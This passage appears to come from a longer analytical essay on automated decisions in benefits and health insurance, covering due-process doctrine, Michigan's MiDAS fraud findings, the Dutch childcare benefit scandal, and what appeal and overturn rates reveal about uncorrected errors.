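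The first factor depends on how much she needs the benefit and how long a correction would take. If the benefit is all she has to live on, her position resembles that of the recipients in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, even if the program has no income test. But Powell reasoned about recipients as a group, so her particular hardship may not change the result.

The second factor requires an estimate of how often the software is wrong. Wages are easy to document, which weakens the case for an oral hearing. But the woman can correct a mistake on paper only if she knows what it is. Eldridge received a summary of the evidence and could send someone to inspect his file. A notice that her income is too high, without the employer or the weeks in question, would give her much less to respond to.

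An overall error rate can also hide a fault that affects one group. Powell held that procedures should reflect the risk of error in most cases, not in rare exceptions. Suppose software is wrong in 2% of all cases, but in every case where a person has two part-time jobs. The overall rate makes a check look unnecessary, although a check would help nearly everyone in that group.

On the third factor, software makes it cheaper to terminate benefits but does little to reduce the cost of a hearing. A written review costs less than a hearing. The state could send the woman the wage record, wait for her reply and have an official compare the two before the benefit stops. The three factors probably favour at least a written review if the benefit pays for essentials and the software makes a substantial number of errors.

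*Adaptable Due Process*, a law-review article, argues that changes since the 1970s may require courts to reweigh the factors for welfare recipients. Agencies now end benefits through automated eligibility decisions that are hard to challenge, more recipients have jobs they could lose by attending a hearing, and cuts to legal services have made it harder to find a lawyer. These changes mainly weaken review after the decision, because the right to appeal gives less protection to recipients who cannot realistically use it.

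### Irreparable harm and injunctions

Someone who expects irreversible harm can ask a court for a preliminary injunction, an order that stops the agency from acting or makes it restore a benefit while the case continues. An American federal court will normally grant one only if the claimant shows that she is likely to win, that she is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favours her, and that the order is in the public interest. The Supreme Court set out this test in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008).

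Irreparable harm is close to what we have called non-compensable harm. Courts do not usually count a temporary loss of income as irreparable, because back pay can replace it. A claimant therefore has a better chance of proving irreparable harm if she shows what the loss will lead to, such as an eviction next week or the end of her medication.

Eldridge benefited from a similar argument before he lost his case. The law normally requires people to use an agency's own appeals before going to court, but Powell excused Eldridge from this partly because he had a plausible claim that back pay would not repair the damage if his benefits were wrongly ended. Yet when Powell considered disability recipients as a group, he treated back pay as a reason to let benefits stop before a hearing. The Court thus accepted that Eldridge might suffer irreparable harm but rejected a rule that would have protected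 everyone in his position.

The District Court had ordered the government to restore Eldridge's benefits while the court considered his case. An order like this gives one person much the same protection as delaying the decision's effect, but that person has to find a lawyer and persuade a judge before the harm occurs. Few people will manage that within a month or two of losing their income.

### When waiting does the irreversible harm

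Irreversible harm often occurs while a decision is being checked, though the argument so far has assumed that it does not. For example, a patient who needs urgent treatment can die while a doctor checks whether the treatment is right.

Suppose 2 in every 100 treatments that a hospital's software proposes would seriously injure the patient, and a doctor's check catches half of these errors. The check prevents one serious injury per 100 patients. If the delay seriously injures 3 in every 100 emergency patients, checking first does them more harm than good. For patients who can safely wait, the same check prevents the injury and the delay does little harm. Hospitals make a similar distinction when they let staff give some emergency medication before a pharmacist approves the order.

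Irreversibility therefore favours prior approval only when wrongly delaying a decision would do less harm than wrongly acting on it. That depends on what happens to the person during the check. If an insurer lets an urgent operation go ahead while a physician checks the software's refusal, the insurer risks paying for an operation it doesn't cover, but the patient doesn't risk dying while waiting.

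The law allows the government to act first for similar reasons. In *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the U.S. Supreme Court cited earlier cases in which officials had seized food unfit for human use, or mislabelled vitamins, and held a hearing later. The government can compensate a merchant whose food was wrongly seized, but if officials wait and the food is bad, people who eat it may die.

Sometimes both acting and waiting risk irreversible harm. The OECD gives the example of climate policy, where a government may be unable to recover money it spends on early action, but waiting may allow irreversible warming. The same difficulty arises when software recommends detaining a suspect. He cannot get the time back if he is wrongly detained, but he may kill someone if he is wrongly released. Since both errors are irreversible, a judge deciding which to risk also needs to know how likely each one is, how serious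 its consequences would be, and whether another day would bring better evidence.

Waiting can also do irreversible harm in benefits administration, though the harm is harder to see. If a program has a fixed budget, payments to ineligible people may delay help for eligible applicants, some of whom may lose their homes. An agency that can borrow or draw on reserves may be able to wait without delaying help for others.

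## What happened when fraud findings took effect before anyone checked them?

Michigan and the Netherlands both acted on suspected benefit fraud first and dealt with objections afterwards. Michigan used software to accuse people of unemployment fraud, set their penalties and begin collecting the money. The Netherlands used software to pick out childcare benefit claims that looked doubtful, and officials then demanded the money back. People in both places could appeal, but each government wrongly pursued tens of thousands of people before changing its approach.

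### How MiDAS found people guilty of fraud

From October 2013 to August 2015, the MiDAS software could take a case from the first suspicion to seizing someone's wages without any employee of Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency looking at it. The software applied fixed rules, which the agency called logic trees. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described the process in 2020 in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a lawsuit brought by five claimants.

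A case usually began when a former employer objected to the claim, or when MiDAS found a mismatch between the person's benefits and the wages that employers had reported for the quarter. MiDAS spread the quarterly total evenly over thirteen weeks. A dissenting judge in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.*, a 2023 appeal in the same dispute, gave the example of a woman who drew benefits in January and earned $1,300 at a new job in March. MiDAS would have credited her with $100 every week of the quarter and treated her January benefits as improper. The agency's records listed Khadija Cole, one of the five claimants, as earning exactly $733.45 every week from early April to late June 2014.

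MiDAS then sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire that asked whether she had intentionally given false information and why she had believed she was entitled to benefits, with answers such as "I needed the money". The claimants alleged that the form did not tell people what the agency suspected, according to the summary of their complaint in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (Clay, 2019). An older form had told them this and warned that the agency would find fraud if they did not reply, but the agency left both out of the new one.

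Claimants who used the online system had 10 days to answer, and those who used paper had 14. If a claimant did not answer in time, MiDAS recorded that she had knowingly and intentionally misled the agency. The software had no way to assess intent, and some multiple-choice answers led to a finding of fraud even if the claimant also said she had not meant to give false information.

The software usually made its findings at night. It then sent the claimant two notices and a list of overpayments, demanding repayment of the benefits plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. Patti Jo Cahoo, the first of the five, received a demand for $7,095 in benefits and a penalty of $28,380.

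If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, MiDAS sent another demand, this time with interest. If she still did not pay, it arranged for the state and federal tax authorities to hand over her tax refunds. The agency took part of her wages if the refunds did not cover the debt.

Missing data made the findings even less reliable. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records the *Detroit Free Press* obtained, which suggest a fault in importing data. MiDAS often accused people of fraud without all the necessary information.

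Employees took part in some cases and could carry out any stage except generating the questionnaire, but they used the same logic trees. The companies that helped build MiDAS argued that examiners, not software, had decided most of the five cases. The district court replied that this made little difference, because the rules required a finding of fraud whenever someone failed to answer. In Kristen Mendyk's case, an agency witness said an examiner had made the findings, but the file showed automatic status changes a few seconds apart, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

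### Why the notices produced so few appeals

Michigan's process resembled delayed effect in one respect, because a finding became final only after 30 days without a protest. The federal appeals court relied partly on this in 2023, when it held in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* that the four remaining claimants could not sue two of the agency's supervisors. The agency had accused the claimants after their benefits had ended, and it took money from them or refused them new benefits only months or years later. The court reasoned that no earlier case had clearly established that the forms and appeal procedures were unlawful in these circumstances, but it did not decide whether they were.

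People still drawing benefits had less protection. The agency announced in the notices that it was ending any active claim. In 2019, assuming the facts in the complaint were true, the same court had held that the agency had to offer people a hearing before cutting off their benefits.

A period for objection protects people only if they know about it, and MiDAS was poorly suited to notifying them. It could examine claims up to six years old, according to the complaint. By then many claimants had moved or stopped checking their online accounts.

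Cahoo had stopped claiming benefits in 2013. The following year, the agency posted its questionnaire to her online account and emailed her to check the account, without indicating that the message was important. She admitted that she sometimes deleted the agency's emails. The agency wrote to Mendyk at an address she had left. Several letters came back, but the agency kept collecting and took $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and wages. Michelle Davison gave the agency a new address by telephone, but it did not resend the questionnaire.

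The claimants' accounts were not always reliable. Cahoo's testimony suggested she had known something about the debt earlier than she claimed. Hyon Pak said he learned of the findings when the government took his tax refund, yet someone had opened his online account on the day the agency posted them. In a 2021 opinion in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan dismissed Pak's claim but let the other four continue.

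People who read the notices did not necessarily learn how to respond. Two different notices had the same title and form number. They explained why the agency thought it had overpaid the claimant, but not why it thought she had misled it on purpose. They also did not mention that someone with a good reason could appeal late.

Michigan's Auditor General found that about 90% of calls to the state's unemployment line went unanswered during a period in 2014, according to a press release from the Michigan House Democrats. Callers who reached the collections department with a question about an appeal had to hang up and dial another number, because the agency did not transfer calls between its lines. In April 2016 the auditor also found that inadequate notices in 2014 had kept people from appealing in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused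 At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

The agency sometimes took people's money even when they had appealed promptly. Grant Bauserman received a demand for $19,910 in December 2014 and protested on time, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). The agency passed his protest to the state's hearings office, which sent it back. In June 2015 the agency took his tax refund, although he had been entitled to his benefits all along. It finally read what he had submitted and declared its findings void at the end of September, almost ten months after the accusation.

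Bauserman was one of many people contesting the agency's decisions. The backlog of appeals waiting for a judge peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). The backlog had begun to grow before MiDAS started, and it included appeals unrelated to fraud.

### What the published error rates measured

Several figures for MiDAS's errors are in circulation, and they count different cases.

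| Published figure | What it counts | Who reviewed the cases |
|---|---|---|
| 93% wrong | 20,965 of 22,427 cases that software decided | The agency, in 2016 |
| 85% wrong | 40,195 cases that software decided | The agency, by August 2017 |
| 44% wrong | 22,589 cases that software began and an investigator handled | The agency, by August 2017 |
| 70% wrong | 43,928 of 62,784 cases, with and without an investigator | The agency, by August 2017 |
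| 8% affirmed | Fraud findings that people appealed | Judges, as counted by the Auditor General |

The best-known error rate, 93%, comes from a partial review. MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), and the agency re-examined 22,427 of them. The Associated Press (2017) reported that it upheld only 1,462. The agency did this review itself, as FOX 17 (2016) reported at the time, although the appeals court's 2019 opinion attributed it to the Auditor General. The figure is more credible because the agency had no obvious reason to exaggerate its own mistakes.

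The completed review found an error rate below 93%, so that figure should not be applied to everyone MiDAS accused. The breakdown in the table comes from *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*, by SBAM, Michigan's small-business association. If the 40,195 automatic cases include the 22,427 that the agency had already reviewed, the agency reversed about three-quarters of the rest.

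The Auditor General found that judges affirmed 8% of the fraud findings that came before them on appeal. The other 92%, which Open Minds described as an error rate, includes findings that judges dismissed, modified or sent back to the agency, as well as those they reversed. People who appeal may also have better cases than those who don't, so these results may not represent all fraud findings.

The completed review helps with that last difficulty because it covered people who had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed, according to Associated Press' *Michigan reverses 70% of unemployment fraud cases* (2017). The agency reversed 70% of these findings, so a failure to appeal was very poor evidence of guilt, yet the logic trees had treated a failure to answer the questionnaire as proof of it.

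A reversal did not always mean that the agency had paid the right amount. Someone who misreported her wages by mistake might still owe some money, but not a fraud penalty. Mendyk conceded that she had reported the wrong amount but maintained that she had not done so on purpose.

The number of people wrongly accused is less certain than the number of cases. Carr, in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, says about 40,000 people were wrongly accused. But the 62,784 cases in the completed review involved 49,910 people, because some people had more than one case. If the ratio of people to cases was the same among reversed cases, those cases involved about 35,000 people. Carr's figure may be a count of cases.

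### What changed when staff had to issue the findings

The agency's director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after employees told her that the software was finding fraud too often. The U.S. Department of Labor wrote to her the following month that an automated system was not allowed to make such findings. She replied that her staff had searched the federal rules and found no such limit. In November the department formally found that Michigan had broken those rules.

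CSG, a consulting company on the project, had advised Michigan to have examiners review the software's recommended decisions from the start. This would have been prior approval, although examiners would have needed a manager's approval to reject a recommendation, which made it easier to agree. CSG also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they considered it too harsh on claimants.

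Involving staff appears to have reduced errors, but many remained. On review, the agency reversed 44% of the fraud findings in cases that went to an investigator, compared with 85% of those that software decided alone. The investigators may have made less difference than this gap suggests, because the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases.

Many of the errors that remained came from the rules the staff followed. About halfway through these cases, the agency had reversed 6,872 of 14,454, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In 72% of the reversals, the agency had originally averaged the person's quarterly wages. An investigator who accepted those averages could read the whole file and still reach the wrong answer.

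In January 2017 a federal judge ordered the state to stop collecting money on findings from the automated period unless staff reviewed and affirmed each one and gave the claimant a new notice. The governor also signed a law prohibiting fraud findings made without human involvement, the Associated Press (2017) reported. A settlement in February 2017 made the August 2015 changes binding, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017).

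These changes gave claimants two protections they had lacked under MiDAS. An employee had to look at the case before the agency could accuse someone of fraud, and the agency had to justify its old findings before it could keep collecting on them. The review also helped people who had never opened a notice, since they didn't have to appeal to benefit from it.

A finding was still difficult to correct once it had entered another legal process. Mendyk and Cole both filed for bankruptcy and, while their cases were pending in early 2017, signed agreements admitting fraud. The agency's bankruptcy unit routinely sent files to the state's lawyers so they could oppose cancelling debts that arose from fraud findings, but it had no procedure for checking whether those findings were valid.

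### Whom the $20 million settlement left out

The agency's review led it to refund more than $20.8 million. But the refunds did not cover the harm people suffered while the state had their money, and Carr reports that some lost their homes or went bankrupt. Bauserman and others therefore sued for damages.

The Michigan Supreme Court allowed such claims in July 2022, by four votes to three. The majority held that the state could owe damages for violating its own constitution unless another branch of government had provided an adequate remedy, and found no such remedy here. Three months later, the state agreed to pay $20 million. About 3,000 people were eligible, according to Carr. A court approved the settlement in January 2024, more than eight years after Bauserman sued.

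According to the State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022), the settlement excluded anyone from whom the state had first collected money before March 9, 2015. That date is six months before Bauserman sued, on September 9, 2015, and state law gives people six months to give notice of a claim. The state had argued that the six months began when it issued the fraud findings, which would have made Bauserman too late as well. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that they began when the state first took someone's money. Bauserman and a second claimant, Teddy Broe, could continue, but a third, Karl Williams, could not.

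This cut-off fell about 17 months into the 22 months when MiDAS made fraud findings automatically. The people the state collected from first had often been without their money the longest, yet they could not join. The state began taking Mendyk's refunds and wages in May 2014, so Mendyk would have been too late.

People from whom the state never collected anything also received nothing from the settlement, and there seem to have been many of them. In the review of 22,427 cases, the agency reversed 20,965 findings but had to refund only 2,571 people. A fraud finding could still harm people who had no money seized. According to the complaint, Cahoo learned of hers when the agency refused her new claim for benefits, and she later lost her home because she could not pay the rent.

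### How Dutch officials reclaimed childcare benefit

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in monthly advances. After the year ends, the tax authority calculates what they were entitled to and reclaims any excess. From 2013 the authority used a model to score applications by the risk that they were wrong. Officials then examined the highest-scoring applications by hand, but the model's output did not include the reasons for a high score.

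The model selected the cases. Officials then asked parents for contracts, invoices and proof of payment, decided whether the evidence was sufficient and reclaimed the benefit if it was not. Unlike a MiDAS fraud finding, a demand for repayment was usually an official's decision.

Officials also chose targets without the model. If they suspected a childminding agency of fraud, they could treat all the parents who used it as suspects. In 2014 they stopped the benefits of parents who used an agency in Eindhoven. The National Ombudsman concluded in *Geen powerplay maar fair play* (2017) that the treatment of 232 of these families had been disproportionately harsh.

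A parent could object to the tax authority, but under Dutch administrative law an objection does not normally suspend a decision. While it considered the objection, the authority could stop the monthly payments at once, demand repayment for earlier years and deduct the debt from the family's other benefits. The authority took far longer than the law allowed to decide many of the Eindhoven parents' objections. It also refused the usual instalment plan if officials decided that a parent had acted intentionally or with gross negligence.

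Two parliamentary inquiries later examined these practices. *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020), the report of the first, found that the authority had violated basic principles of the rule of law and criticised parliament and the administrative courts as well as officials. The government resigned the following month. *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law", 2024), the report of the second, broader inquiry into fraud policy, again found failures in all three branches of the state.

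### Why Dutch courts upheld the all-or-nothing rule

The debts were large because the tax authority treated parents as entitled to nothing for the year if they could not prove that they had paid the full cost of childcare, including the part the benefit did not cover. Suppose childcare cost €12,000, the benefit covered €10,000 and a parent could prove payments of only €11,500. She would have had to repay all €10,000 because of the missing €500.

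Parents who lost their objection could go to a district court and then to the Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State, the highest court for these cases. For years the Division upheld the rule. It interpreted the childcare legislation as giving no right to a partial benefit when a parent had not paid the full cost, and the law on recovering benefits as requiring the authority to reclaim the entire amount, whatever the effect on the family. Under that interpretation, judges had no power to reduce the debt, even if they sympathised with the parent.

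The Division abandoned both readings on 23 October 2019. It ruled that the authority could base the benefit on the costs a parent had actually paid, and had to weigh the consequences for the parent before deciding how much to reclaim. Parliament had not changed the provisions that the Division had previously treated as mandatory. In a 2021 review of its own rulings, the Division acknowledged that it had kept to the strict interpretation for too long.

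Some arguments supported a strict reading. Judges are not supposed to replace a law because they dislike its results, and parents in different parts of the country should get the same answer. But because the rulings were consistent, each new one also confirmed how the authority treated everyone else under the rule.

### The Dutch repair

Since introducing a flat payment at the end of 2020, the Dutch government has paid at least €30,000 to each parent it recognises as a victim. Parents with greater losses can ask for more. By the end of 2025, it had assessed over 69,000 applications, and compensation averaged about €40,400 per recognised parent. The government is at risk of missing its target of finishing by the end of 2027.

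Many applicants have therefore had to go through a second administrative review to repair the effects of the first. They must again show what happened to them, sometimes with documents from more than ten years ago. An assessor can fairly easily calculate how much the authority wrongly reclaimed, but establishing whether the debt caused a divorce or the loss of a job is harder.

The debts also affected children who had never claimed a benefit. A separate scheme pays them between €2,000 and €10,000, depending on their age. The District Court of The Hague is due to rule on 25 November 2026 in a case in which three children claim damages of their own.

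### Too few appeals in Michigan, the wrong rule in the Netherlands

Judges in Michigan rarely upheld the fraud findings they reviewed, so they could evidently tell that something was wrong. Their rulings helped few people because so many of the accused never appealed. In the Netherlands, parents did object and go to court, but the officials and judges who heard them applied the rule that had produced the debt.

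In the model of approval and review, both problems lower f, the share of errors that review corrects. If everyone's chances are similar, f is the share of wrongly treated people who appeal multiplied by the share of their appeals that succeed. In a hypothetical example, review corrects 4.5% of errors whether 5% of these people appeal and 90% of them win, or 90% appeal and 5% of them win.

The remedies are different, however. In Michigan, clearer notices and a working telephone line would have brought more cases before judges who were willing to reject the agency's findings. Better notices would have helped Dutch parents much less before October 2019, because the courts were ruling that they had to pay, and faster rulings would not have changed that outcome.

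Prior approval could have failed in either country for the same reason that review failed in the Netherlands. Someone who checks only whether a decision follows a rule will approve it even when the rule is wrong. Some Michigan investigators relied on averaged wages, as officials running Australia's Robodebt scheme later did, and Dutch officials applied the all-or-nothing rule by hand. Prior approval would have caught these errors only if the approver had asked whether the claimant worked in the weeks in question, or whether a parent who had paid nearly all of her bill should lose the entire benefit.

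## How many wrong decisions does an appeal system reach?

The US federal government requires some health insurers to report how many denials people appeal and how those appeals end. These reports show, on a larger scale than in Michigan, how few decisions appeals can reach.

The appeal rate is the share of adverse decisions that people appeal. The overturn rate is the share of appealed decisions that reviewers change in the appellant's favour. Multiplying the two gives the share of all adverse decisions that appeals reverse.

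### Appeals against American health insurers

HealthCare.gov is the federal marketplace for people who buy their own health insurance. In 2024 its insurers denied about 85 million claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks, or 19% of those they received, according to *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. Patients appealed at least 262,982 of these denials, or about 0.3%. KFF reports that insurers upheld 66% of the appealed denials, but its counts give 63%. Either way, appeals reversed about one denial in 900.

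People appeal much more often in Medicare Advantage, where the government pays private insurers to cover older and disabled people. These insurers require prior authorization for many expensive treatments. In 2024 they fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests, 7.7% of the total, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. Appeals therefore fully or partly reversed about 9.3% of denials (0.115 × 0.807), or roughly 380,000.

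The rates are even higher for skilled nursing facilities, where patients recover after leaving hospital. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers admission requests to 19 insurers in June 2024. The table compares these figures with KFF's, which include those for the few services that need prior authorization in traditional Medicare.

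| Decisions | Appeal rate | Overturn rate | Share of denials reversed on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthCare.gov claims, 2024 | 0.3% | 34% | 0.1% |
| Traditional Medicare prior authorization, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 1.8% |
| Medicare Advantage prior authorization, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% |
| Medicare Advantage nursing-facility admission, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% |

The HealthCare.gov figures concern payment for treatment that patients have already had. A hospital can sometimes correct and resubmit a rejected claim, but the original still counts as denied even if the insurer pays the new one. Of the reasons insurers gave for in-network denials, 5% were about medical necessity, 25% were administrative, such as a duplicate or late claim, and 36% were listed as "other". Many of the 85 million denials may therefore have been correct or cost the patient nothing.

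None of these figures separates denials that software made or proposed from those that people made unaided. They show how far appeals reach in a field where insurers use a lot of software, but not how often the software is wrong.

### What the reversals imply about errors

Suppose that every appeal reaches the right answer. Let a be the appeal rate, v the overturn rate and u the share of unappealed denials that are wrong. The share of all denials that are wrong is then:

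av + (1 − a)u

For Medicare Advantage in 2024, this comes to 9.3% plus 88.5% of u. Insurers report a and v, but nobody reports u, because no one reviews most of the denials that people don't appeal. The table shows how much the result depends on u.

| Unappealed denials that were wrong | All denials that were wrong | Wrong denials that appeals corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.3% | 100% |
| 5% | 13.7% | 68% |
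| 10% | 18.1% | 51% |
| 25% | 31.4% | 30% |
| 80.7%, the same as appealed denials | 80.7% | 11.5% |

Every row fits the published figures. If every unappealed denial was correct, appeals corrected every error. If the unappealed denials were wrong as often as the appealed ones, about 81% of all denials were wrong and appeals corrected roughly one error in nine. The last column is f in the model of approval and review, so the overturn rate alone is not enough to determine whether an organisation can safely rely on appeals.

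The true share could be above 81% only if people with good cases were less likely to appeal than people with bad ones. That could happen if the patients who most needed treatment were too ill to appeal.

### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

People choose which decisions to appeal. A doctor with twenty refusals will probably contest those she expects to win, so the overturn rate can be high even if most of the refusals were correct.

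An audit doesn't have this problem if the auditor picks the cases at random. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2022) sampled 250 prior authorization denials that 15 of the largest insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. Coding experts reviewed every file, and physicians examined the medical records in some. The inspectors estimated that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That year, insurers reversed more than 80% of the denials that people appealed.

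The audit also allows a rough estimate of u. People appealed 7.5% of Medicare Advantage denials in 2019, so appeals reversed about 6% of all denials. If each reversal corrected one of the errors the inspectors were counting, errors equal to 7% of all denials remained among the 92.5% that nobody appealed, so about 8% of unappealed denials were wrong. If no reversal did, about 14% of unappealed denials were wrong. Appeals therefore corrected at most about half of the errors. These estimates are rough because the audit covered one week and 15 insurers, while the appeal figures cover the whole program for a year.

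When the Michigan agency reviewed its unappealed fraud findings, it reversed 70% of them. That is about five times even the higher estimate of the error rate for unappealed Medicare Advantage decisions, although appellants usually won in both systems.

More people have appealed Medicare Advantage denials since the audit, and their success rate has stayed above 80%. This suggests that the earlier appeals had not included all the strong cases. But nearly nine in ten denials still go unappealed, so many strong cases may remain even if most unappealed cases are weak.

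Appeals correct a far smaller share of errors when insurers deny payment for treatment the patient has already had. The same audit estimated that 18% of the payment requests insurers denied met both Medicare's rules and the insurer's own. In 2018, Medicare Advantage insurers denied 56.2 million payment requests and reversed 258,524 of those denials on appeal. If 18% of the 2018 denials were wrong, appeals corrected about one error in 39. The real share was probably higher, because doctors and hospitals in an insurer's network can dispute a denial through a separate process.

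Missing paperwork is another reason the overturn rate can differ from the error rate. KFF points out that a successful appeal may mean only that the first request lacked a document. The insurer may have been right to refuse on the evidence it had, and Powell made the same point about disability appeals in *Mathews v. Eldridge*. But insurers also told the HHS Office of Inspector General that some files had too little documentation when the Office's reviewers found that the existing records were sufficient. The patient has to wait in both cases, and only someone who reads the file can tell them apart.

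Reviewers also make mistakes. HealthCare.gov patients first appeal to the insurer that issued the denial. If the insurer upholds it, some patients can request an independent review, but they did so for only 4% of upheld denials. Too little information is public to calculate how often they won. KFF cites a study of four states in which independent reviewers overturned almost half of all the denials they reviewed, but only 30% of denials for cancer genetic tests. The low overturn rate on HealthCare.gov could therefore mean that its insurers made better decisions, or that they were less willing to admit bad ones.

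A type of care with a lower overturn rate can still have more wrong denials per request. In June 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of requests for skilled nursing facilities and 65% of requests for long-term care hospitals, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*. They reversed 95% of the appealed nursing-facility denials but only 36% of the appealed long-term hospital denials (the second figure is from HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*). If these overturn rates were the error rates for all denials, insurers would have wrongly refused about 11 of every 100 patients who requested a nursing facility and 23 of every 100 who requested a long-term hospital.

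### Why people do not appeal

*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1981) divides the path from an injury to a dispute into three steps: naming, blaming and claiming. The injured person must first recognise the harm, then hold someone responsible for it, and then ask that person or organisation for a remedy. One example is shipyard workers who for years took trouble breathing to be part of the job, and claimed compensation for asbestosis only after they came to see it as a disease.

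People can drop out at any of these steps, so the appeal rate can be very low even if no single step stops most of the people who were wrongly refused. Suppose 70% of wrongly refused patients notice the refusal, 60% of those think the insurer is at fault, and 30% of those appeal. Then only 12.6% of wrongly refused patients appeal.

Some people don't appeal a decision because they don't know about it. If an insurer refuses a scan, the doctor may order a cheaper one without telling the patient about the refusal. Similarly, some of the people MiDAS flagged for fraud never saw the notices.

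Others know about the decision but don't blame the organisation that made it. A patient who reads that a treatment is "not medically necessary" may conclude that her doctor asked for too much. For *The Appeal of Internal Review* (2003), Cowan and Halliday interviewed homeless people in England who had not challenged a council's refusal to house them. Some thought the official had simply applied the rules. Others did not know they could ask for a review, doubted that the council would judge itself fairly, or were too worn out by the first application to start again.

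Many insured Americans do not know that they have a right to appeal. In a 2023 KFF survey, 40% of respondents believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, 51% were unsure, and 9% thought they did not. People with Medicare were the most likely to know, at 58%, compared with 45% of those with Medicaid, the public program for people on low incomes, and 34% of those with marketplace plans.

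Knowledge of appeal rights cannot explain the whole appeal rate. The share of Medicare members who know their rights is far higher than the 11.5% appeal rate in Medicare Advantage. This holds even allowing for a difference in what was measured, since KFF asked about outside appeals and the 11.5% counts appeals to the insurer. Only one in ten insured adults who had a problem with their insurance in the previous year had filed a formal appeal.

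Not appealing a small bill can be sensible. If a patient thinks she has one chance in three of getting $90 back, the appeal is worth $30 to her, which may not justify an afternoon of telephone calls. An insurer that wrongly refused a million such bills would keep $90 million if no one appealed.

A nursing-facility stay is worth far more, but the patient is often old, ill and recovering from surgery. A patient who stays during her appeal may have to pay for the extra days if she loses. The HHS Office of Inspector General found that insurers refused skilled nursing care to 40% of the nursing-home residents who requested it, compared with 11% of other patients. It has asked Medicare's administrators to find out why. Some of the difference may be legitimate, since residents already receive some care, but many of them would struggle to appeal alone.

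Doctors can appeal for their patients, but this takes time away from treating other patients. Perhaps partly for this reason, appeal rates differ widely between Medicare Advantage insurers, from 1.6% at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS Health. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated medical group, so its doctors may have less reason to appeal its decisions. AI tools could make appeals easier for doctors and patients to write, but they would not help a patient who doesn't know that her insurer has refused her treatment.

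People do not always appeal most often where they are most likely to win. In traditional Medicare in 2022, they appealed 19.6% of denied requests for ambulance transport and won 26.3% of those appeals. For certain medical equipment, such as powered wheelchairs and artificial limbs, they appealed only 1.5% of denials but won 63.9% of those appeals. Appeals reversed about 5% of the ambulance denials and 1% of the equipment denials.

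### What someone needs to know to contest a decision

A notice of the right to appeal is of little use to someone who cannot tell what went wrong. When Medicare coverage of a nursing-facility stay is about to end, the facility must give the patient a notice. Only patients who appeal receive a separate document with a detailed explanation, according to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). This avoids writing explanations that would go unread, but patients have to decide whether to appeal before they see the detailed reasons.

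*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2018) proposes telling people what would have changed the outcome. In its example, a lender tells a rejected applicant that it would have approved the loan if her income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000. The lender does not have to reveal how its model works, and an applicant who actually earns £45,000 can see that the lender has the wrong figure.

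A counterfactual explanation can expose a wrong fact more easily than a wrong rule. Among the denials it judged mistaken, the HHS Office of Inspector General found some in which an insurer had required an X-ray before approving a more advanced scan, although Medicare's coverage rules did not require one. A patient who learned that an X-ray would have changed the decision might just get one. To object to the requirement, she would also have to know whether it came from Medicare or the insurer.

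Henin and Le Métayer make a related distinction in *Beyond Explainability* (2022). An explanation describes how a system reached its result, while a justification gives reasons to think the result is right under an outside standard, such as a law. A person who disputes a decision is challenging its justification, so she needs to know which standard the organisation claims to have met.

The information that helps most therefore depends on the error.

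| Error | Information that would let the person find it |
|---|---|
| The insurer added a requirement of its own | The requirement and the rule that permits it |
| The reviewer overlooked a document | A list of the documents the reviewer had |
| A database contained the wrong earnings | The employer, the amount and the weeks |
| Software predicted recovery from other patients' records | The prediction, how staff used it and which facts about the patient it left out |

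Experiments in this field often measure whether people feel fairly treated, which is easier than finding out whether they can get an error corrected. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita et al., 2023) showed 267 people an imaginary loan decision. An explanation made participants feel better informed, and a chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer, but the study found no evidence that human oversight affected either judgement. An organisation could use such results to make people more content with wrong decisions, so a better test would be whether people with good cases appeal more often and win.

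### The nH Predict lawsuit

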